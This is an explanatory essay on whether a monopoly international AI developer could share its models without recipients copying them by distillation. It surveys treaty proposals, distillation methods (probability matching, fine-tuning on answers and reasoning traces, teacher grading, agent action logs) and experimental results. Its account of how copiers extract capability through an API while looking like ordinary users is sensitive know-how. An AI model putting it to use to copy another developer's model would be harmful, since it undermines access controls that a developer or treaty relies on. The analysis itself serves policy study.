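# Distillation and the exclusivity of a single international AI developer: can a monopoly share its models without being copied?

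## One permitted developer, a promise to share, and the problem of copying

Some plans for governing advanced artificial intelligence would let one international body develop it and have states ban everyone else from doing so. States that accept the ban would receive a share of the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a body of this kind, and *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty for another. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review two more proposals that include a joint international laboratory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no settled definition. Forethought uses a demanding one, under which an AGI can do essentially every economically useful task that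 people do, and do it more cheaply.

Such a plan has one monopoly developer, which gives recipients (states, firms and institutions) access to its models. The developer's position depends on exclusivity, meaning that nobody else has, or can build, a model of comparable ability. A ban on rival laboratories guards against outsiders who start from nothing, but recipients have a head start because they can question the monopoly developer's models, keep the answers, and use them to train their own models.

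### Models, weights and copies

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a long calculation that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, determine what it produces. The developer sets these weights through training rather than by hand. In training, the model receives a passage from an enormous collection of text and gives a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar and facts and is quite good at solving problems.

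Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Treaty proposals use this measure because, as Scholefield and colleagues explain, models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Computation also needs physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it easier to monitor than data or ideas. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a treaty would require monitoring or forbid the run.

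The first stage of training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well continue with five more, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training, a later and usually cheaper stage, uses example answers and graded attempts to turn the base model into a useful assistant or an agent that carries out tasks.

A developer that wants others to benefit from a finished model can give them the weights. Recipients can then run the model on their own computers and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights on its own machines and offer access through an application programming interface (API). Users send requests over a network and receive outputs, and the developer can log requests, limit them or cut users off.

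But others can copy some of a model's abilities even if the developer keeps the weights at home. Suppose a ministry has API access to a strong model and owns a weaker base model. It sends the strong model a hundred thousand problems in medicine, law and programming, saves the answers, and post-trains its own model to give similar ones. This is called distillation, with the strong model as the teacher and the ministry's model as the student. The ministry never sees the teacher's weights, and the student's weights are different, but the student can now do some things that only the teacher could do before. How much it gains depends on the outputs it learns from, the training method, and how good its base model was.

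### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues give their consortium four characteristics: it is exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

From the start, MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world permitted to train models above a compute threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. This is low, a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act places a model in its systemic-risk category. Signatory states would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, to block larger runs. Later, the states would also monitor specialised chips and refuse to export them to states that did not join or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, could continue as before. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to get more out of each FLOP, so they propose lowering the threshold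 over time.

The consortium's researchers would start with systems at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones whose safety they could prove. They would move to stronger systems only after they had succeeded. If the proof failed, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The site would not be connected to the internet. Staff would have to pass strict background checks and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking, and they could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving.

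The fourth characteristic contains the promise to share. Any state could join, and all members would receive the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be medical advances and scientific breakthroughs like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They point out that such knowledge costs next to nothing to share with one more country. The consortium would also share general-purpose systems once it judged them safe enough, and any profits member states made from using them would need to be shared too.

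In its early years, then, MAGIC would hardly face a copying problem, because a new cancer drug reveals very little about how to build the model that found it. Copying becomes a risk when members begin to use the general-purpose systems, but the paper says little about that stage and mentions neither API access nor distillation. It does discuss a related leak. If the consortium published a way to get the same ability out of a smaller model, outsiders could apply the method to the largest existing models and make them much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want all research vetted before it is shared, even with signatories. They also accept that inclusiveness and security conflict, and suggest broad participation in the ban with narrow participation in the most advanced research. The same caution would presumably have to cover a model's outputs, but the paper does not extend it to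 them.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought published its proposal as work in progress on 26 January 2026 and warned that many of the specifics are probably wrong. They are still useful, because few plans on this scale include treaty language. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s.

The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the votes that go with it, and the other founders would share 15 per cent. Later members, including companies, could buy 23 per cent, though companies would get no vote. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries in "good standing", half split equally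 among them and half by population. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the development.

Good standing is the status through which a country outside the project receives benefits, and the draft attaches two conditions to it:

- The country has verifiably not tried to train AI models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's permission.
- It has not engaged in cyber attacks or other aggressive action against member countries.

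A non-member country that meets the project's conditions receives a fraction of the profits. It may buy API access to the models the project has chosen to open, and trade for new products that AI has developed. The project also promises not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, and to give a fair share of resources that become valuable. Countries that fail the conditions get none of this and lose all AI-related trade. Members receive the same benefits as non-members that meet the conditions, plus influence over decisions, a return on their investment and the right to buy frontier chips. They too need approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP, and must accept oversight to verify that the resulting model cannot meaningfully automate AI research.

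Training on the project's outputs appears nowhere in this list. A country could buy API access, collect outputs for a year, train a student on them with a run below 10^27 FLOP, and meet both conditions to the letter. (That threshold is a thousand times the one in MAGIC, so it leaves others far more room to train. Whether any threshold of this sort would catch distillation is a further matter.)

The draft leaves room for a rule against copying. Forethought's summary describes the API access as "restricted", without specifying how, and the treaty text gives the project ownership of its models and other intellectual property, so a contract for access could forbid distillation. The project's voters would also decide, by a two-thirds majority, whether a country is in good standing. They could use that vote to punish a country for distillation, but the current text doesn't require countries to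 promise to avoid it.

The draft spells out protections only for the weights. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and distribute the parts among the founding members, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The draft considers a model secure if even a state could not steal it through a cyber attack and nobody could realistically alter it to make it unsafe. A recipient that buys a model's outputs and trains on them would not be stealing the model in this sense.

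### Why one developer

The case for a monopoly begins with the risks of a race between developers. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that safer designs carry a "safety tax" because they are slower to build or less capable, so the unsafe system wins in a competitive market. They also think that testing a finished system is too late, because abilities can grow quickly during training, and someone must be able to stop a run partway through. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, make a similar argument for MAGIC. As the world's only AGI project, it could study how to control powerful systems without pressure from competitors.

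Forethought asks for less: "at least a short-term monopoly". It is concerned with the intelligence explosion, a possible period in which AI does AI research and progress speeds up sharply. A developer with a clear lead could slow down during that period, and Forethought thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. The developer could also bring forward the less dangerous uses, ban some others, and guard the weights more easily.

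*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI with Miotti as lead author, has three phases and a longer timescale. The first is a halt intended to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for 20 years. The second sets up international institutions to keep that arrangement stable, including a single international laboratory called GUARD. The third focuses on powerful AI that stays under human control. One reader of the announcement suggested that GUARD could earn money like a company, by selling stock and API subscriptions. Its API customers would then receive outputs that they could use to train their own models.

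These plans need exclusivity to last for very different lengths of time. The copying lag is the time between a teacher model's release and the arrival of a student model that roughly matches it. A one-year lag would be long enough for a developer that wants a few months of exclusivity, but too short for a plan that needs decades, unless the monopoly developer stays ahead of the copies or keeps its best models to itself.

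Many people doubt that a monopoly is a good idea. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warn that in the worst case an oppressive or illegitimate government could control it. Forethought lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, objects that a careful developer with no rivals could still lose control of what it builds. He would rather have everyone pause, with a single developer as a later option. Miotti argues for an outright ban in the more recent *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

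### Why share

Anyone who wants a monopoly has to persuade other states to accept it. Hausenloy and colleagues argue for sharing the benefits on grounds of fairness, because developing countries have little influence over the leading companies and are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. They also treat membership and its benefits as a core incentive. Forethought puts more weight on incentives and wants countries outside the project to gain from it, especially those that could steal weights or race ahead with less care, so that they have something to lose. Under Wood's proposal, countries that give up some of their own AI ambitions get a guaranteed and substantial share of what AI produces.

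ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and international security, argues that few states will back binding limits on the most dangerous AI unless the deal also gives them access to the technology. It cites as a precedent the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the ControlAI plan, says the plan mostly leaves out the politics of enforcement and incentives. The same objection could be made to any plan without such a bargain.

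States want different things from sharing, however. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) distinguishes economic development from technological self-determination, which is a country's wish to have its own AI capabilities and not depend on foreign ones. (Leading states also have other motives, such as winning allies and making the loss of a race seem less damaging.) A monopoly developer can do a lot for economic development, but it cannot fully satisfy a wish for self-determination without ceasing to be a monopoly. A recipient with that wish therefore has an obvious reason to distil the developer's models.

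### Money, products and access

Clare and colleagues divide what a leading AI power could share into development resources, access to AI systems, and financial proceeds. A rival would need development resources, such as chips and training expertise, so a monopoly developer has to share them sparingly. That leaves money and access. Sharing access to a model is different from sharing the finished products that the model helps to make.

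Money is the safest of these to share if the developer is to stay exclusive. A dividend carries no information about the model behind it, although a government could spend it on chips. Clare and colleagues note that financial transfers may not satisfy states that want a part in the technology itself. Finished products, such as a medicine or a new material, reveal little more than money does, except that a large database of a model's predictions can serve as training data. But the monopoly developer decides which problems to work on, and recipients with other problems have to wait.

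Access to a model removes that drawback. A hospital can ask about the patient in front of it, and a ministry can ask about its own tax code. Clare and colleagues consider access relatively easy to share, and the dangers they identify are misuse and sharper competition as capabilities spread. Copying is one way for capabilities to spread, and it doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems, because a recipient can use a model's outputs as training data. A monopoly developer that shares its models therefore has to know how much of their ability a recipient can rebuild from the outputs, how long that takes, and whether the developer can prevent it without making the access useless.

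## What each kind of shared output lets a recipient train

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers something faster and cheaper (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A recipient could distil a monopoly developer's models in the same way, but the outputs it receives limit which methods it can use. The original method needs the probabilities that a model computes before it picks an answer, while later methods need only text.

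### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name. Their teachers were networks, or groups of networks, that classified images and speech. Such a network gives each possible answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a network processes a photograph of a BMW and gives "car" a score of 4, "garbage truck" 2 and "carrot" 0. (The example is adapted from the paper, but the scores are made up.) At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2 they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

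An ordinary training label for a photograph of a car contains only the word "car". The model's output probabilities also show that the photograph looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, and a higher temperature gives such small differences more weight in training.

The student processes the same photographs, and training brings its softened probabilities qᵢ closer to the teacher's pᵢ. Where Hinton and colleagues know the correct answer, they train the student on that too. The full loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

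L = (1 − λ) · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + λ · (−log s)

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Here s is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at temperature 1, and λ sets how much the correct answer counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small λ. A higher temperature also weakens the corrections from the softened probabilities, and the factor T² compensates.

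Suppose one student has exactly the teacher's scores and another has the truck and carrot scores swapped. Both give "car" a probability of 0.87, so −log s is 0.14 for each, and training on the label alone would not distinguish between them. At temperature 2, the sum is 0.83 for the first student and 0.99 for the second. Training on the full loss would raise the second student's truck score and lower its carrot score.

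Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, at temperature 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they raised one parameter, which set the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had presumably learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. If a monopoly developer shares probabilities, a recipient's model can therefore learn about kinds of input that the recipient never submitted to the developer's model.

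A language model does this kind of classification each time it picks the next token (a word or piece of a word) from its vocabulary. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two passages can lead to the same next token but give the other tokens different probabilities. A student that matches the probabilities learns from those differences too. If the developer returned only the chosen token, the method would be the same as ordinary training on text.

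Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe a variant in which the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. If the student makes a mistake in a proof, it gets guidance on how to continue from there, which it could not get from a proof the teacher wrote. The recipient needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and normally a student with the same vocabulary as the teacher.

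### Training on text alone

With text alone, the simplest method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, as the ministry with the hundred thousand problems did. Training makes each token of an answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and q is the student's probability for it. This is the usual training loss for language models, except that the teacher wrote the text. Answers are the most direct way to teach a student something it doesn't know, such as a drug interaction or the syntax of a new programming library.

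The weakness is that the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes, and it has seen few examples of how to recover from them. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a remedy, describes such a student as imitating the teacher while ignoring its own errors. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from older work on imitation learning, in which the harm from small errors grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the harm.

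Fine-tuning on reasoning traces uses the same loss, summed over the trace and then the answer. The student learns the steps in between, such as how to split up a problem, check a result, or drop an approach that isn't working. To measure how much such steps matter, Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, fine-tuned a model on answers from a model twice its size to 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general tasks. The student solved 67.8 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems when the answers included the working, and 31.4 per cent when they gave only the final results. Some of that gap may come from teaching an already capable model to answer without working things out. Removing the working did not lower programming scores, probably because a program already contains much of the reasoning behind it.

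Jiang had switched off the teacher model's separate reasoning mode, so its ordinary answers included the reasoning steps. A developer that hides reasoning traces but lets its models explain their answers still releases the kind of material that Jiang's student model learned from.

The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, did it like this:

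1. The teacher answers a problem four times, and the student makes eight attempts at it.
2. The teacher compares the answers with the attempts and writes between 4 and 12 criteria, each with a weight, that target what the attempts lack.
3. The teacher marks each attempt as a pass or a fail on every criterion, with no information about who wrote it.
4. Each attempt earns a reward r = Σₖ wₖvₖ / Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and vₖ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less so.

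The answer to one of their problems depends on whether n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 can be a multiple of 2024. It can't, because n³ + 3n² + 2n equals n(n+1)(n+2), which is always even, so adding 1 gives an odd number. The weights of the five criteria added up to 22. An attempt that factorised correctly but missed the argument about odd and even numbers earned 17/22, or 0.77. An attempt that made up a derivation and guessed 337 met only the criterion for stating a final answer, and earned 5/22, or 0.23. When a model gave each attempt a single overall score instead, the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.55.

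Grading gives the student a judgement of its own mistakes, which the teacher's answers don't contain. Hong and colleagues compared the methods on four mathematics competitions, using an openly available teacher so that they could see its probabilities. The student averaged 15.6 per cent before training. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised this to 17.3, matching the teacher's probabilities along the student's own attempts raised it to 32.8, and grading with criteria raised it to 45.9. The teacher scored 56.5. The fine-tuning run was short, so its small gain isn't the limit of what a student can learn from answers.

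Hong and colleagues also found out why the probabilities did worse. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt at a competition problem, the criteria gave the correct one the higher reward about 90 per cent of the time. The teacher's probabilities favoured the correct one only about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher can assign a low probability to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style and a high probability to a fluent but wrong one.

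Grading helped much less outside mathematics. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the student's score on one mathematics competition rose from 24 to 65 per cent, but it gained less than one point on a difficult science test and 1.6 points on a health test. One explanation is that grading improves how a student uses facts it has already learned, but cannot easily supply facts that never appear in its attempts.

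A teacher model can help train a student that never sees its solutions. It can write a programming task and the tests that a correct program must pass. The student attempts the task, a computer runs the tests, and reinforcement learning favors the attempts that pass. Because the tests determine the reward, the student can find solutions the teacher never gave and, in principle, surpass the teacher. The method works best where a computer can check the result. The student learns nothing if all its attempts fail or all of them pass, and a faulty test can reward incorrect work.

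Toner considers creating training data a common use of distillation today. Tasks and tests are training data, just as answers are.

### Forms of access, from products to weights

The table below orders the forms of access by how much of the model they expose.

| What the developer shares | What a recipient can train with it | What an honest recipient loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Narrow models, if the product is a large set of predictions | The medicine, material or forecast itself |
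| Answers | A student fine-tuned on answers, graded by the teacher, or practising on the teacher's tasks and tests | Help with problems the developer did not choose |
| Records of an agent's work | A student fine-tuned on sequences of actions and their results | The means to check what the agent did |
| Reasoning traces | A student fine-tuned on the steps behind an answer | A way to find out why an answer went wrong |
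| Token probabilities | A student that matches the teacher's probabilities | A measure of how sure the model is |
| Customised fine-tuning | A specialised teacher, for use with the methods above | Adaptation that instructions alone cannot achieve |
| Weights | Any of these students, or a modified version of the model itself | Private use that the developer cannot cut off |

Moving from sharing finished products to sharing answers makes the biggest difference to what a recipient can train. A model that answers questions can also grade work and write exercises, so sharing its answers gives recipients a grader and a task writer too, unless the developer restricts what they may ask. The ranking also doesn't match how much a recipient gains from each kind of output. In Hong and colleagues' mathematics experiment, text-only grading produced a better student model than token probabilities did, so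 a developer that withholds the probabilities may protect less than it expects.

An agent's record lists its actions and their results, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, the error messages it received and what it tried next. A student model can learn from this record how to carry out a long task and recover when a step fails. The developer can't easily hide the record from a customer whose own computers do the work. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the exchange. The model sends a request to use a tool, the customer's software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. The customer therefore sees every request and result. A bank would probably insist on seeing them if an agent were changing its accounts.

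In 2026 the leading companies sell answers and agents widely but mostly hide raw reasoning traces. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or nothing. Its newest models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it, and several may refuse to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. The customer receives the full trace only in encrypted form, which the customer's software sends back when the conversation continues. OpenAI's API also withholds the text of its models' reasoning, including GPT-6.2 Astra's. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* offers summaries on request, though some customers may have to verify their organisation first. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series.

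Summaries give honest users much of what they lose when a model's full reasoning is hidden. Google recommends reading them to understand failures and improve prompts. A medical regulator auditing a decision would be worse off, because it would have only another model's paraphrase of the reasoning. Anthropic explains on its support page *Preserved thinking* that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation and has tightened the rules for reusing it in long conversations. It accepts that some legitimate software needs changes as a result. Customers can also pay more, because conversations that lose their stored reasoning can produce much more output.

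Token probabilities are hard to get from OpenAI's reasoning models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one contributor wrote that none of these models had offered them since the first, o1-preview. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got up to 20 probabilities per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra, so it probably returns none. The probabilities from GPT-5.4 covered only a tiny part of the vocabulary, and they were for the model's own output, not a student model's. Honest users also have reasons to want token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer describes using them as a rough measure of confidence when a model sorts items into categories. A hospital could use them in the same way to decide which cases a doctor should look at.

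With customised fine-tuning, the recipient uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version of its model on them but keeps the weights. A recipient could use this to turn a general teacher into a specialist and then distil the specialist. Song and Zheng report gains from preparing a teacher on its student's unfinished answers before distillation begins, although this requires more control than a hosted service usually gives.

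OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to a notice that customers quote in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and existing custom models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters complains that instructions and retrieved documents are not enough to keep a personality consistent. A country that wants good results in a minority language might also find them insufficient.

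A recipient that has the weights has the whole model, so it doesn't need distillation. Toner explains that distillation only lets a recipient speed up or skip some stages of a training process that it must still run itself. Weights also let the recipient read the model's reasoning, as the blog post *what is reasoning* illustrates with GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI has published. A recipient without weights can't keep its data entirely to itself and depends on the developer for continued access. States that want technological self-determination would mind this most.

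### Why copying looks like ordinary use

A developer that shares answers freely would struggle to identify and refuse only the requests that serve distillation. At the API, Jiang writes, a distillation query is "indistinguishable from a legitimate one". A request contains a question and perhaps some documents. The training happens later, on the recipient's computers, where the developer can't see it. A medical school might request worked solutions to 5,000 diagnostic problems for its courses, and a ministry might send an identical request to train a model.

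Requests for grading and task writing are no easier to recognise as distillation, because schools also ask for essays to be marked against criteria and software firms routinely ask for tests.

A recipient may decide to train on outputs long after requesting them for another purpose. For example, a hospital may be legally required to keep all the advice it receives, and years later someone may decide to train a model on the archive. The developer could not have detected this plan when the hospital sent its requests, because nobody had made it yet.

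Patterns across many requests can still give some sign of copying, and companies look for them. But Toner warns that many of the measures they might take would also flag legitimate activity and interfere with normal commercial use. This problem would be worse for a monopoly developer whose recipients are states, because a country's hospitals, schools and ministries would together send millions of questions on every subject, which is roughly what someone collecting training data would send.

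## How close a distilled copy comes to the original

Distillation threatens a developer's exclusivity only if the student model comes close to matching the teacher. A near-equivalent copy would pass three tests:

1. It scores about as well as the teacher on standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models.
2. It does about as well on tasks unlike those it trained on.
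3. Its owner can go on improving it without the teacher.

Benchmark scores are the easiest part of the original's performance for a distilled copy to match, and the easiest to measure, so most of the evidence is about them. If a copy also performed well on unfamiliar tasks, the developer would lose its exclusivity until its next release. If that copy's owner could then keep improving it without the developer's models, the developer would probably not regain exclusivity.

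### Style before ability

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and said they nearly matched it. The makers of one, Vicuna, put its quality at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

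However, imitation training made the 13-billion-weight model worse at factual questions. Its score on Natural Questions, a benchmark of facts found in Wikipedia, fell from 20 to 15 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. More training data of the same kind did not improve scores on this or any other benchmark in the study.

The student had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student also wrote a list 13 per cent of the time before distillation and 81 per cent of the time afterwards. The distilled student's answers sounded authoritative, and crowd workers without subject knowledge missed the errors.

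Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, the same model scored 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. A recipient that wants to copy one skill is therefore better placed than one that wants to build a general rival.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, and that light fine-tuning only helps it use what it already has. Larger base models improved the results far more than extra imitation data did. The researchers expected companies with a real lead in base models to keep it, but they had tried only simple ways of collecting answers and had not used the teacher, ChatGPT, to grade the student's work. ChatGPT also had no separate reasoning traces to copy.

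### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose traces anyone could read. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes six students, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on 800,000 samples generated with R1. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students, although it expected that doing so would improve them considerably.

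The table compares R1 with a student of 32 billion weights. The last column shows a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages on a single attempt.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | Distilled student | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 72.6 | 47.0 |
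| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 71.5 | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9 | 57.2 | 40.2 |

On benchmarks, the student scored 3 to 10 points below a teacher about twenty times its size and beat the model that learned by practice alone. Students built on weaker base models did worse, and the one with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9 on AIME.

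A copier may need less than a few weeks' worth of queries. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted, and fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on those. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. It rose further to 56.7 per cent, compared with Gemini's 60.0, when the software made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

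AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so those percentages stand for 8, 15, 17 and 18 correct answers. The final gap between student and teacher was one problem, too small to show which was better.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. When Muennighoff and colleagues instead picked 1,000 at random, by trace length alone, or for variety alone, AIME scores were around 30 per cent lower on average. Training on all 59,000 gave little improvement over the chosen 1,000. Correctness mattered little, since only 54 per cent of the chosen answers were right. But the selection relied partly on the length of Gemini's traces, so the researchers had to collect the large set first.

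*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the fact that 1,000 examples were enough as evidence that pre-training had already given the model the ability to reason, and that the examples only brought it out. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that larger-scale distillation can do more. It compared one of DeepSeek's students, which has 7 billion weights, to its base model. The student solved more problems even when both had many attempts at each one, so it had probably learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

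A weak base model still limits what distillation can achieve. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on primary-school word problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. On harder mathematics, training on questions and answers alone gave 11 per cent, and the traces raised this only to between 12 and 16 per cent.

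### A formula for the student's quality

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how student quality depends on the teacher, the student's size and the amount of data. They trained many pairs of models, with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens. Their students matched the teacher's probabilities during pre-training. They judged each model by its loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted this formula:

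L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from the results.

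The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, so its loss approaches the teacher's. The teacher's own size and training data affect the student only through L_T. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the two factors that multiply the last bracket. Beyond some point the increase outweighs the reduction and the student gets worse, so a student with limited capacity may learn less from an excellent teacher than from a good one. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

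A developer can also use the formula to decide when to distil. Ordinary training always matches distillation if the student has enough data and computation. Below a threshold that rises with the student's size, distillation is more efficient if a teacher already exists or has other uses. If someone must train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training is better.

A recipient of shared models has a teacher that someone else paid to train. If a treaty also limits the recipient to small training runs, distillation becomes more attractive relative to ordinary training. The exact figures would not apply to most recipients, because these experiments used the teacher's probabilities and fairly small models.

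### Agents and long tasks

Mathematics problems have short answers, but an agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, so small differences in reliability add up. If any error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task about 90 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the completion rate falls to about 37 per cent. A student model trained by imitation is also weak at recovering from mistakes, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that good benchmark scores can hide this weakness.

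In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested distillation on agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a current commercial model, as the teacher. The API hides Luna's reasoning, so they trained the student models on its actions, either alone or with the short reasoning summaries the API returns. The students could do their own reasoning before each action.

They used two benchmarks. In AppWorld an agent operates everyday applications for a user, and in SWE-bench Verified it repairs reported faults in real software. For AppWorld they recorded 270 runs by the teacher. For the software tasks they recorded 4,000 and kept the 2,970 that succeeded. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks. These are the success rates, in per cent, for a student with 32 billion weights:

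| Test | Teacher | Student before | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, single tasks | 89.3 | 11.5 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| AppWorld, whole scenarios | 82.1 | 3.6 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.2 | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 |

The student improved a lot for so little data, but it remained far below the teacher. It reached about two-thirds of the teacher's success rate on single AppWorld tasks and about two-fifths on scenarios, where the agent must complete three related tasks, so it was also less consistent. The summaries that help honest users follow a model's reasoning also raised the student's scores by 7 to 15 points.

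Some of the remaining gap comes from the set-up. In the software tests, the student reached its text limit in more than a third of attempts, compared with fewer than a tenth for the teacher. Kopiczko and colleagues also used small student models and a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. A state with a large base model could presumably do better.

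There was no sign of a capacity gap here. On AppWorld, students of Luna did better than students of a weaker open teacher, which scored 60.7. A student with only 4 billion weights reached 48.2 per cent with Luna's actions and summaries, against 34.5 with the open teacher's. A monopoly developer therefore can't count on its model being too far ahead to copy.

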